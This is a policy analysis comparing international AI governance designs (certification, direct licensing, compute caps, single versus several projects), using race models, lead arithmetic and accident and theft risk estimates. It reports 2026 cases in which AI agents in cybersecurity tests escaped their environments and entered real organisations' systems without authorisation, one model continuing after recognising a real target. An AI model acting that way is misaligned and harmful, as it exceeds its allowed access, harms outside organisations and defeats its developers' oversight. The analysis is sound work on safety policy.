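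Two papers from the summer of 2023 set out the second form. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, which monitor whether jurisdictions adopt good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. It also mentions that future rules might limit access to powerful AI in places with inadequate governance. A month later Robert Trager and his co-authors published *International governance of civilian AI: A jurisdictional certification approach*. As Belfield describes it, their International AI Organisation would be modelled on the same bodies and certify jurisdictions, whereas an agency like the IAEA would monitor companies and facilities. He regards the difference as a matter of degree.

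The idea of using chips as the incentive has a separate history. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, starts from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to make commitments on both peaceful uses and dangers. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead in AI in a similar way. *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), a podcast about the essay, explains that they would do this by regulating AI supply chains.

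The US government has already tried to tie access to AI chips to a country's status. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US rule divided countries into close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia that could not buy the chips at all, and a large group in between. The groups reflected American foreign policy, not a common standard for AI regulators. By May 2025, before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal it. Companies and importing states would have little reason to reorganize around a certificate that one government can cancel, so the trade penalty should be in a treaty.

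Certification would spare governments from letting foreign officials decide about their leading companies, and it could use existing regulators. The European AI Office can examine general-purpose models, demand corrections and impose fines, and according to the Cyprus Mail enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The United States, which has most of the frontier projects, has no comparable federal regulator to certify. A national regulator might also go easy on a national champion, and the certifying body might notice only after an accident.

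The trade penalty would also affect the projects unevenly. Losing access to chips would cripple the middle powers' joint project but hurt the Chinese project less, since China makes some of its own chips. The penalty would hardly threaten the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in chip production and could in principle cut off American companies, but they are allies who depend on American protection. Certification would therefore mainly constrain the states least likely to lead the race.

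With three projects, direct licensing looks better to me than certification in most respects, because it needs only a few teams of examiners, who can apply the same standard everywhere. Certification becomes more useful if the regime also covers dozens of companies below the frontier, which no international staff could supervise one by one.

### An IAEA and an NPT for AI

Belfield combines elements of both forms. His International AI Agency would write common standards for risk assessment, testing and security, and check that projects meet them, but it would not forbid anything by itself. It would first compare what companies publish with what they promised and with the findings of independent testers. Later it would monitor data centres remotely, and eventually it might inspect them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the benefits of the technology.

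The prohibition would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the NPT restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that did not meet the agency's standards, though a state could buy again once it complied. Members would also have to track their own chips. Belfield thinks a register could start with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Later steps would add random audits and features built into the chips, such as a limit on how fast they can exchange data, which would make it hard to join them into a large cluster.

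Belfield and colleagues estimate that the controls would affect fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield also argues that the controls would take effect quickly, because chips go out of date within a few years and a stockpile would not keep a state at the frontier for long. Critics of an IAEA for AI object that a model is software, with no material to inspect. Belfield replies that a training run is as physical as uranium enrichment, since it needs expensive equipment and a great deal of power. This argument is convincing for the largest runs, but it fails if better algorithms or training spread over many small sites make large clusters unnecessary. Belfield accepts that his proposals would then be much less attractive.

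China is the harder problem. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, because of general rivalry, Chinese objections to the export controls and fears of espionage. The Chinese project would then have no licence and no inspectors, the same gap as in MacAskill's coalition. Unlike the present controls, Belfield's chip agreement would let China buy advanced chips if it accepted safeguards. He admits that some states would still resent the agreement, as some resent the NPT, for dividing the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. His fourth institution, an American-led allied project, would operate alongside these rules or gradually replace the separate companies.

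### Hassabis's testing body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind and is now its chair, proposed a smaller first step. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under federal supervision. He told Axios he hoped the body would be at work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

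The body would set benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Evaluators would test for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for deception, and for attempts to get around safety limits. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter and keep some secret so that companies could not train for them. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. If necessary, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

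Amodei's outline for American legislation includes a power to block unsafe models. He wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation to have that power from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The plan has two gaps as the basis for a licence. First, it reviews a model only when the model is finished, and an organization becomes a "Frontier Lab" by building a frontier model, whereas a licensing regime would require permission before building one. Second, the penalty is exclusion from the American market, which would not deter an army or a Chinese company that sells only at home. The Cyprus Mail, which reports that Hassabis compared the body's eventual international role with the IAEA's, also notes that an organization funded by the companies it examines would need strong safeguards for its independence. The plan could still give the United States a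 regulator for an international body to certify, and its tests could become the common tests in every licence.

### One licence, two ways to set the cap

Suppose the authorizing body licenses the three invented projects directly. The licence for the Chinese project might read as follows, with all figures invented.

- Beijing holds the licence for one named laboratory and promises that no other organization in China, military or civilian, will train above the threshold.
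- The laboratory files a safety case 60 days before each large run, and the body's evaluators test the model at agreed points during training.
- The laboratory may neither release a new model nor use it to develop a successor until the evaluators approve.
- It reports stolen weights or a loss of control within 24 hours.
- Inspectors from other states check random racks but never handle the weights.
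- If any of the three projects reports a serious danger, all three stop for two weeks, and longer if the evaluators confirm it.

The American and joint projects could accept almost the same licence text, but they would disagree about the compute cap. If the parties wanted to reduce the compute used in frontier work from 100 units to 60, they could either give every project the same cap or let each keep 60% of what it has.

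| Project | Present compute | Equal caps | Proportional caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Chinese | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| Joint | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |

With equal caps, the American project gives up 30 units and its whole advantage, while the joint project gives up nothing. Washington would object that it is giving up compute to make the others equal. With proportional caps, the joint project loses 8 units and might doubt that 12 are enough to stay at the frontier. China would have nearly the same amount either way, but it would match the Americans under equal caps and have only three-fifths of their compute under proportional ones. It would object to a treaty that makes its second place permanent. A compromise halfway between the two would give the projects 25, 19 and 16 units, so the bargaining over quantity is mostly between Washington and the middle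 powers, while Beijing bargains over its compute relative to the Americans'.

Real shares would change the dispute. If the United States has 75 units, China 14 and the joint project the remaining 11, an equal cap of 11 takes away 64 American units, or 85%. Proportional caps with the same total of 33 leave the United States about 25 units and China fewer than 5. China then also has a large stake in the quantity, and Washington seems very unlikely to sign an equal cap.

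A proportional cap also needs a date on which to measure "present" compute. If the treaty announces a future date, governments will buy chips until then, and the caps will end up higher than intended. The drafter should choose a past date, although states that were building data centres at the time will complain.

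## Estimating how each design changes the race

Washington and Beijing would argue over caps because caps determine how far each project is ahead of the next, and a project with a comfortable lead has time to stop and repair a fault. For each design, drafters therefore need rough estimates of how much competition reduces safety and how much time the leading project has to fix problems.

### Why competitors cut safety

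*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model that researchers still cite. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team randomly receives a capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

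A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. $\mu$ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If $\mu$ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by moving from the bottom of the ability range to the top.

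Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All $n$ teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The price is that in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

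$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{risk of disaster} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams all choose complete safety. With $\mu = e = 1$, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A team in a field of five seldom wins, so it has little to lose by being reckless when it does.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table uses their formulas with $\mu = 1$.

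| Teams | Enmity 1, nobody knows | Enmity 1, everybody knows | Enmity 0.5, nobody knows | Enmity 0.5, everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| Three | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| Five | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all raise the risk. When everybody knows who is ahead, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so it takes almost no precautions when the second team is close behind. The exception is that additional teams can slightly lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that had to take risks to compete.

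The percentages depend on an invented $\mu$, so only the comparisons between them are useful. Halving the enmity among five teams that know each other's strength cuts the risk from 83% to 67%. Merging the five teams into two at full enmity would have the same effect. A licensing regime that makes rivals less afraid of each other could therefore reduce the risk as much as a large merger. In the simplest case, the risk depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so a merger that makes the remaining teams twice as hostile must halve the number of teams to keep the risk from rising.

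Inspectors under a treaty would reveal how far each project has got, which the result on information suggests could raise the risk. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and a licence lets the authorizing body set safety directly. If evaluators could hold every project to $s = 0.9$, the risk would be 10% with two teams or five.

Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for real AI development. It has one finish line and one winner, while AI developers keep releasing new systems and overtaking each other. It assigns capability at random, though real projects know roughly how their compute compares. It also leaves out regulators and customers who may refuse an unreliable product. The assumption that disasters come only from skimped precautions does the most to favor an exclusive mandate. In the model, a single team has no rivals, so it would choose complete safety and run no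 risk, whereas a real monopoly could still make honest mistakes.

### What a lead is worth

If a lead buys safety, the next step is to measure it. Assume that every project's training compute grows fivefold a year and that capability depends only on compute. A rival with compute $B$ then reaches the front-runner's present level $A$ after

$$12 \times \frac{\ln(A/B)}{\ln 5} \text{ months.}$$

Pooling that takes a project from 50 to 100 units is therefore worth about 5.2 months. The next table applies the formula to the three invented projects, which have 50, 30 and 20 units. Its last column adds a secret 5-unit project that a government has hidden from the authorizing body.

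| Design | Front-runner | Next project | Lead over next | Lead over secret project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences without a cap | 50 | 30 | 3.8 months | 17 months |
| Licences, proportional caps | 30 | 18 | 3.8 months | 13 months |
| Licences, equal caps | 20 | 20 | None | 10 months |
| One project per bloc | 70 | 30 | 6.3 months | 20 months |
| Exclusive mandate with pooling | 100 | None | No authorized rival | 22 months |

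If the American project found a fault and stopped for three months, it would still be about three weeks ahead when it resumed under uncapped licences. Under equal caps it would fall three months behind, unless the licence stopped the other projects at the same time. Equal caps therefore need a common stop much more than proportional caps do. They would also leave a secret project closer to the leading licensed one, because they reduce the size of the licensed project but not the secret one.

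Merging the American and joint projects adds 2.5 months to the American lead, but only as long as China does not respond. If the Chinese project grows from 30 units to 42, the lead returns to 3.8 months. If China instead wins over the middle powers, each side has 50 units and the lead disappears. When both sides double their compute by pooling, each is five months further along, but neither gains any time to pause.

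TRT Haber gives the real national shares as 75% for the United States and 14% for China. With these shares, the formula yields a US lead of a little over a year if each country puts everything into one project. If four American companies split the US share equally while one Chinese project has all 14%, the lead drops to about two months. This is the best argument for a national merger, but the size of the lead also depends heavily on whether the other side merges first.

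The length of a lead also depends on how fast compute grows. Having twice a rival's compute amounts to a lead of 7.6 months if compute triples each year, but only 3.6 months if it grows tenfold. A treaty that slows everyone's growth therefore makes the same gap in compute last longer. If a treaty freezes compute, rivals can't catch up by building data centres, only through better methods or theft, which the formula leaves out.

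A pooled project can also use its advantage to move faster. By this formula, MacAskill's training runs, 3 to 10 times larger than otherwise, would reach a given capability 8 to 17 months sooner. This is worthwhile only if the project uses the time gained to pause, so a mandate that funds such runs should set in advance when the project has to stop and for how long.

### Merging the rivals inside one bloc

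Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined a partial merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, revised March 2025). By "western" they mostly mean American, and the merger would exclude China. Their analysis therefore applies to one project per bloc, and only partly to an exclusive mandate that China has signed.

A merger removes domestic competitors, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it reduces racing as much as one would expect. Teams inside the single project may compete with each other. Government rules could also restrain companies without merging them, for instance by requiring them to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. Separate companies can compete on safety too. They have reasons to look for faults in rivals' products, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer systems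 if customers can tell the difference.

Merging the American projects could either lengthen or shorten their lead over China. Pooled compute might give the merged project a longer lead and more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, the point that Hadshar and Davidson consider most critical. But China might merge its own projects, perhaps faster and more efficiently, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. The American project could also become bureaucratic and lose the new ideas that competing laboratories produce. If Washington justifies the merger by the need to beat China, it will be harder for an American president to order a pause, even with a longer lead.

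Hadshar and Davidson guess that a merger would, on balance, intensify the race with China, but they lean against one mainly because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very uncertain and say they could be wrong if China lacks the compute to respond or if regulating several companies proves too hard.

In comments on the paper, some critics thought it naive to expect companies to compete on safety without heavy government involvement, and one asked which regulations the paper meant. Another objected to comparing the two arrangements at the same date, since a merged project that advances faster also meets the dangers earlier, with less time to prepare. By the arithmetic above, a project that gains five months by pooling and then pauses for five months resumes at about the date when it would have reached that level without pooling. The benefit is that its researchers can work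 with the more capable model during those five months, which they could not have done otherwise. If the project doesn't pause, everyone is worse off.

Other commenters questioned whether pooling speeds up research at all, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions, and two teams with identical compute can advance at very different rates. One pointed to nuclear fusion, where research slowed drastically after the field centralized, though others blamed the materials available at the time. If mergers do slow research, the five months in the formula are too many. That would weaken the case for merging to beat China but strengthen the case for an international monopoly, which has no authorized rival and may welcome slower progress.

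### Two national monopolies or several companies

If China answers an American merger with its own, two state projects race each other. In the race model, this can be more or less risky than a race among companies, depending on the number of companies and their enmity. Multiplying the number of teams by their enmity gives 3.5 for seven companies with an enmity of 0.5 and 2 for two states with an enmity of 1, so the merger lowers the risk. Three companies with an enmity of 0.5 would give only 1.5, so merging them into two hostile state projects would raise it.

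States probably do belong at the top of the enmity scale. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. In one of its examples, the American government expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It counts a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, which is an enmity of 1, so it races. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision.

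The stronger reason to fear two monopolies is what governments can do to each other, which the race model leaves out. A company that falls behind can hire away a rival's engineers, but it can't fire missiles at a data centre. Katzke and Futerman compare racing with restraint and don't discuss a race among companies, but much of their argument is still relevant. If China can steal the American project's work, it keeps pace, and the US gains nothing by racing. If it can't steal the work, it has a motive to attack the project before it succeeds.

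They see three ways out, all of them poor. China might not understand what is at stake, but then America would have no reason to hurry. America might keep its progress secret, but the construction, the energy use and the researchers would probably give it away. Or China might think it could still win, but that would require a race too close to leave the safety buffer that advocates of racing promise. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the argument to the Taiwan Strait, where an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis more likely to turn into war.

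A state project would make some of these problems worse than they are among companies today. A rival country could no longer assume that the other side was only building commercial products. Strict secrecy would deter some researchers from joining, and concentrating the work in a few guarded sites would let an attacker destroy most of it at once. However, two state monopolies would make a pause easier to arrange, because two governments can agree on one by themselves, while seven companies would need rules that bind them all.

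Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is within reach because the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better on average by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

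These results depend heavily on how much a state would gain by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always best, and lower two of them. They argue that racing on both sides is worth less than its advocates think because of the dangers, and that racing alone is worth less because the winner may be unable to dominate a rival that is only slightly behind or that steals the model. A state then gets 3 whether it races alone or neither side races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true strictly speaking, but in their table a state that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if the other side races (1 instead of 0). With these payoffs, holding back is as good as racing only if a state is certain that the other will hold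 back too.

The rest of their case therefore rests on the claim that a government that races convinces its opponent that it has to race too. As evidence that a race was still avoidable in 2025, they note that governments were putting little money into frontier systems, that researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and that many leading models had public weights. They also explain that racing leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Their argument implies that the authorizing states should carry out a merger at home after an agreement with China, or at least together with one, because a merger that comes first looks like the start of a race.

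### What the developers did in 2026

The race model predicts that competing companies cut precautions when a rival is close. Anthropic seemed to confirm this in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the model's result that the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team.

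Events that summer fit the model less well. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced the same month that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By then the phrase "pacing the frontier", the title of a July letter, was in circulation. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race behind the safety car, when everyone slows down and nobody may overtake, but added that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement.

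That difference limits what the pauses can show. Both companies had just had trouble with their own systems, so caution and self-interest both gave them reason to pause. Each also slowed down while the other did, and a company loses much less ground by pausing when its rival pauses too. The companies gave up time, but neither has shown that it would let a rival overtake it for good.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. This is a small example of the competition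 on safety that Hadshar and Davidson had in mind, since one company's public promise made it awkward for another to offer less. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a sceptical article from The Conversation republished by EconoTimes, asks whether the call was a safety pause or a strategic retreat.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. It later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company didn't publish a figure, but the lead formula gives a rough estimate. If compute grows fivefold a year, a six-week pause leaves a project where it would have been with about 17% less compute, and a two-week pause is equivalent to losing about 6%.

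On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay, from November to January, in pretraining its next flagship model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the system reliably acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, so it is better evidence than the August pauses were that a company will slow down while rivals are close behind.

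UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) sets out the limits of the delay, though. Smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have moved from building capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following, but they could move back. Anthropic says it will extend the pause if it isn't satisfied by January. The company had raised \$81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the announcement, so it could afford to wait more easily than a developer running out of money.

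Hours later, OpenAI proposed its limits on superintelligence. It complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, NDTV Profit reports. It also wants shared standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. OpenAI is describing the problem in the race model, and its complaint supports common licence conditions more than a single project. The company says it wants many companies to succeed, without a sole winner.

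OpenAI has also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, the measure it would use to set the limits. In the race model, more information about rivals raises the risk, because a team that sees a competitor close behind cuts its precautions. If the companies agreed on a limit first, the same figures would help them check that everyone was keeping to it. For now, OpenAI is publishing without an agreed limit.

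The clearest sign of how competition reduces caution may be the difference between two waiting periods. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei's outline for an American law sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The most natural explanation, though not the only one, is that two months is too long for a company to wait when its competitors don't. The law would not cover Chinese developers, and a licence that did could presumably require an even longer wait.

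## Estimating the risk of accidents and theft

A waiting period helps a developer that already suspects a problem, but even a careful developer with no rival close behind can overlook one. The race model leaves out such mistakes, so a drafter comparing one project with several needs to estimate how likely they are under each design. The drafter also needs to estimate the risk of theft, which can put a dangerous system in the wrong hands even if its developers made no mistakes.

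### Counting the chances of disaster

Suppose each frontier project has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of causing a disaster while the agreement lasts, for example by losing control of a system that then does irreversible harm. If the projects fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster with three projects is $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 5.9%. With seven projects, it is about 13.2%.

Independence means that a failure in one project makes a failure in the others no more likely. If all three have the same hidden flaw and fail together, the chance of disaster stays at 2%. Real projects probably share some causes of failure and not others. Let $q$ be the chance that a shared flaw brings down all three, and $r$ the chance that a project fails through a fault of its own. Each project's total risk is 2% if $(1-q)(1-r) = 0.98$, and the chance of at least one disaster is

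$$1-(1-q)(1-r)^3.$$

| Source of each project's 2% risk | At least one project fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own faults | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Half its own faults, half shared | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Only shared flaws | 2.0% | 2.0% |

An exclusive mandate is safer only if the single project's risk is lower than the combined risk in the middle column. If half of the risk is shared, a single project with a 3% risk is safer than three projects with a 2% risk each, but a single project with a 5% risk is more dangerous.

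The last column matters if one sound project can contain the damage that another does. Readers disputed this in comments on Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought paper. One critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds good and bad ones. The critic thought attackers have the advantage, because people die easily and few defences would work apart from central control of AI development. On this view, one bad draw is enough, and a good draw three months earlier doesn't help much.

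One of the paper's authors answered that one project's good result could save the others. A project that solved alignment could share its method, and one that found strong evidence of scheming in ordinary training could frighten the others into being more careful. The author expects this to hold for the next few years, but thinks it could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that end the world. On that view, the case for a single project gets stronger as AI becomes more capable.

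The urn comparison also depends on the number of systems, not the number of projects used in the table. A single project that trains three dangerous systems in a row still draws from the urn three times. The critic therefore wants a controlled process in which developers inspect each system closely and use the good ones for safety research before they build the next. A project with an exclusive mandate would lose much of its advantage if it trained at full speed.

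### What moves a single project's own risk

If failures are independent, a single project can be almost three times as risky as each licensed project without increasing the overall risk. If all the projects would share the same flaws, the single project has to be at least as safe as each licensed one. The drafter then needs reasons to think that a monopoly would be better or worse at avoiding mistakes.

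A merged project can have all the safety researchers work on the same system and check each other's results. It also has no commercial deadline. Irregular, which tests new models for the leading developers, usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. A merged project could give its testers months, unless fear of a secret rival made it hurry.

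But a single project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its errors. The bureaucracy that Hadshar and Davidson expect could make it slow to act on a warning, and it might rely entirely on one untested way of making systems safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes reducing this last risk by giving each line of safety research its own team, since nobody knows yet which will work. Three licensed projects might try different approaches without such a rule, though they might just as easily copy each other.

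A project with a monopoly might still rush, as the Manhattan Project did. It had no commercial deadline, but Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several of its scientists later blamed its lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The project also accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere with its first test.

### Four developers and one contractor

In 2026, AI agents from several developers reached real computer systems without authorization during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether developers fail independently, although none was a disaster of the kind in the table.

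OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April, a Claude model had reached the internet and then gained access to a real organization's systems. Three organizations were affected, and the two that Anthropic could contact had not noticed.

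All six runs took place in or around a test environment that Irregular had built. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) published it six days later. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta also blamed an error by its testing partner. Google's case became public last, in September. Its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, again in tests that Irregular ran, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

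Irregular says that the failures announced by four developers all came from one issue in a single test scenario, where the name of an invented company happened to match a real web address. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, accepts that the breaches were mostly one problem at one supplier, so they show a problem with managing suppliers more than four developers losing control.

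Irregular benefits from a low incident count, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic's account supports him, because its three incidents happened in three different scenarios and only one involved a matching name. The open internet connection is a more convincing common cause. Irregular has not published a total number of incidents, so outsiders can't work out how often the fault led to harm.

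Separate companies under separate management can still have the same weak point. If four projects each have a 2% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is nearly 8% when the risks are independent, but lower when all four send their models to the same faulty test site. The expected number of accidents is the same in both cases, but the shared flaw makes accidents more likely to happen together.

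The incidents also differed, however. Anthropic says OpenAI's models got past existing isolation before reaching Hugging Face, while its own models went through a connection that should have been closed. OpenAI also reported a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access to make its test realistic. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, two by an OpenAI model and the rest by another developer's models. It thinks one possible cause is that it had not told the agents how they could use the connection.

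The models also responded differently to similar mistakes. Anthropic's oldest model recognized that it was attacking a real system and continued, the next one returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic cautions that these were not controlled comparisons, but the differences suggest that the developers' training had some effect after the common safeguard failed.

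The deepest shared cause may be the difficulty of alignment itself. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is easy, in which case no project fails, and a 10% chance that it is hard, in which case each project fails with a probability of 20%. Each project's risk is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of three fails is

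$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.8^3) \approx 4.9\%.$$

If "hard" meant that failure was nearly certain, and its probability were lowered to match, the figure would fall to about 2%. A single project would offer hardly any protection in that case, because the number of projects matters little when none has a working method. People who favour a halt think no project would be safe enough.

### What rivals found, and what a common tester would miss

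The incidents also show that a single project would lose the warnings that rivals' disclosures provide. Anthropic started its review because its rival OpenAI had published an embarrassing report, and Anthropic then alerted Irregular, which told the other customers. Without OpenAI's report, the April and May cases might have stayed hidden for much longer. A monopoly would need another source of warnings, such as an outside auditor who also sees reports from other industries and research groups.

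Reporting was slow, though. Irregular informed the developers in late July, but seven weeks passed between Anthropic's public report and Google's. Under the 24-hour rule in the sample licence, the authorizing body would have known about all four by the beginning of August, but not in May, because nobody had noticed them yet.

According to Irregular, the fault was hard to notice because fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer that ran 5,000 simulations would still have a 39% chance of at least one incident. A single project that used the same contractor would have been exposed to the same fault, and would probably have encountered it sooner with a larger testing programme.

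A licensing regime creates this weakness if the authorizing body sends the same evaluators to every project, because all the projects can then fail at once at the shared test site. A treaty could require at least two testing organizations with separately built environments, and have each inspect the other's. This would cost more and might produce conflicting results, but a conflict would show where one of them had made a mistake. An exclusive mandate needs the same rule. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models, and that standard should apply under either design.

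### Stealing the weights

An attacker needs only one way in, and Hadshar and Davidson argue that merging projects would reduce the number of possible ways in (the attack surface), because there would be fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. A single project would also have more money for defence than any of its predecessors and, if it were close to a government, access to the best official protection.

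They then list reasons why this might not be enough. The single project is a greater prize, so rivals might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences are ready. Some of the attack surface also grows with the number of people and buildings. In an example from one of them, a government merges three laboratories with 100 employees each into a project with a staff of 1,000, which has one security system but 700 more people whom a foreign service could bribe or threaten.

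A reader replied that a fair comparison holds total resources constant. One project then has the smaller attack surface, because it has to check one set of software instead of three slightly different ones. The two sides have different mandates in mind. A merger that only pools existing resources should be easier to defend than separate projects, but one that also multiplies the budget, as MacAskill's plan would, may not be.

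The same reader was less worried about early attacks, because the thief would get a weaker model. The author was not confident that strong security would be in place by the time the models became dangerous.

Companies differ in how much they care about security, and with several projects a thief can target the most careless one. Another commenter illustrated the risk of having several projects with invented numbers. Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single project. If there are three projects with separate defences, and the agency has to divide its effort, its chance against each might be 33%. The chance that it succeeds at least once is then $1 - 0.67^3$, or 70%. Three projects would be as secure as the single one only if the agency's chance against each were below about 21%.

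How much the least secure project matters depends on how valuable its model is to a thief. In the invented case, the lead formula puts the joint project's model almost seven months behind the American one, so stealing it would not give the thief a frontier model. Under equal compute caps, the three models are about equally good, and the least secure project's weights are as valuable as the others'. A regime that equalizes compute should therefore equalize security too, and test that security before letting the lagging project catch up.

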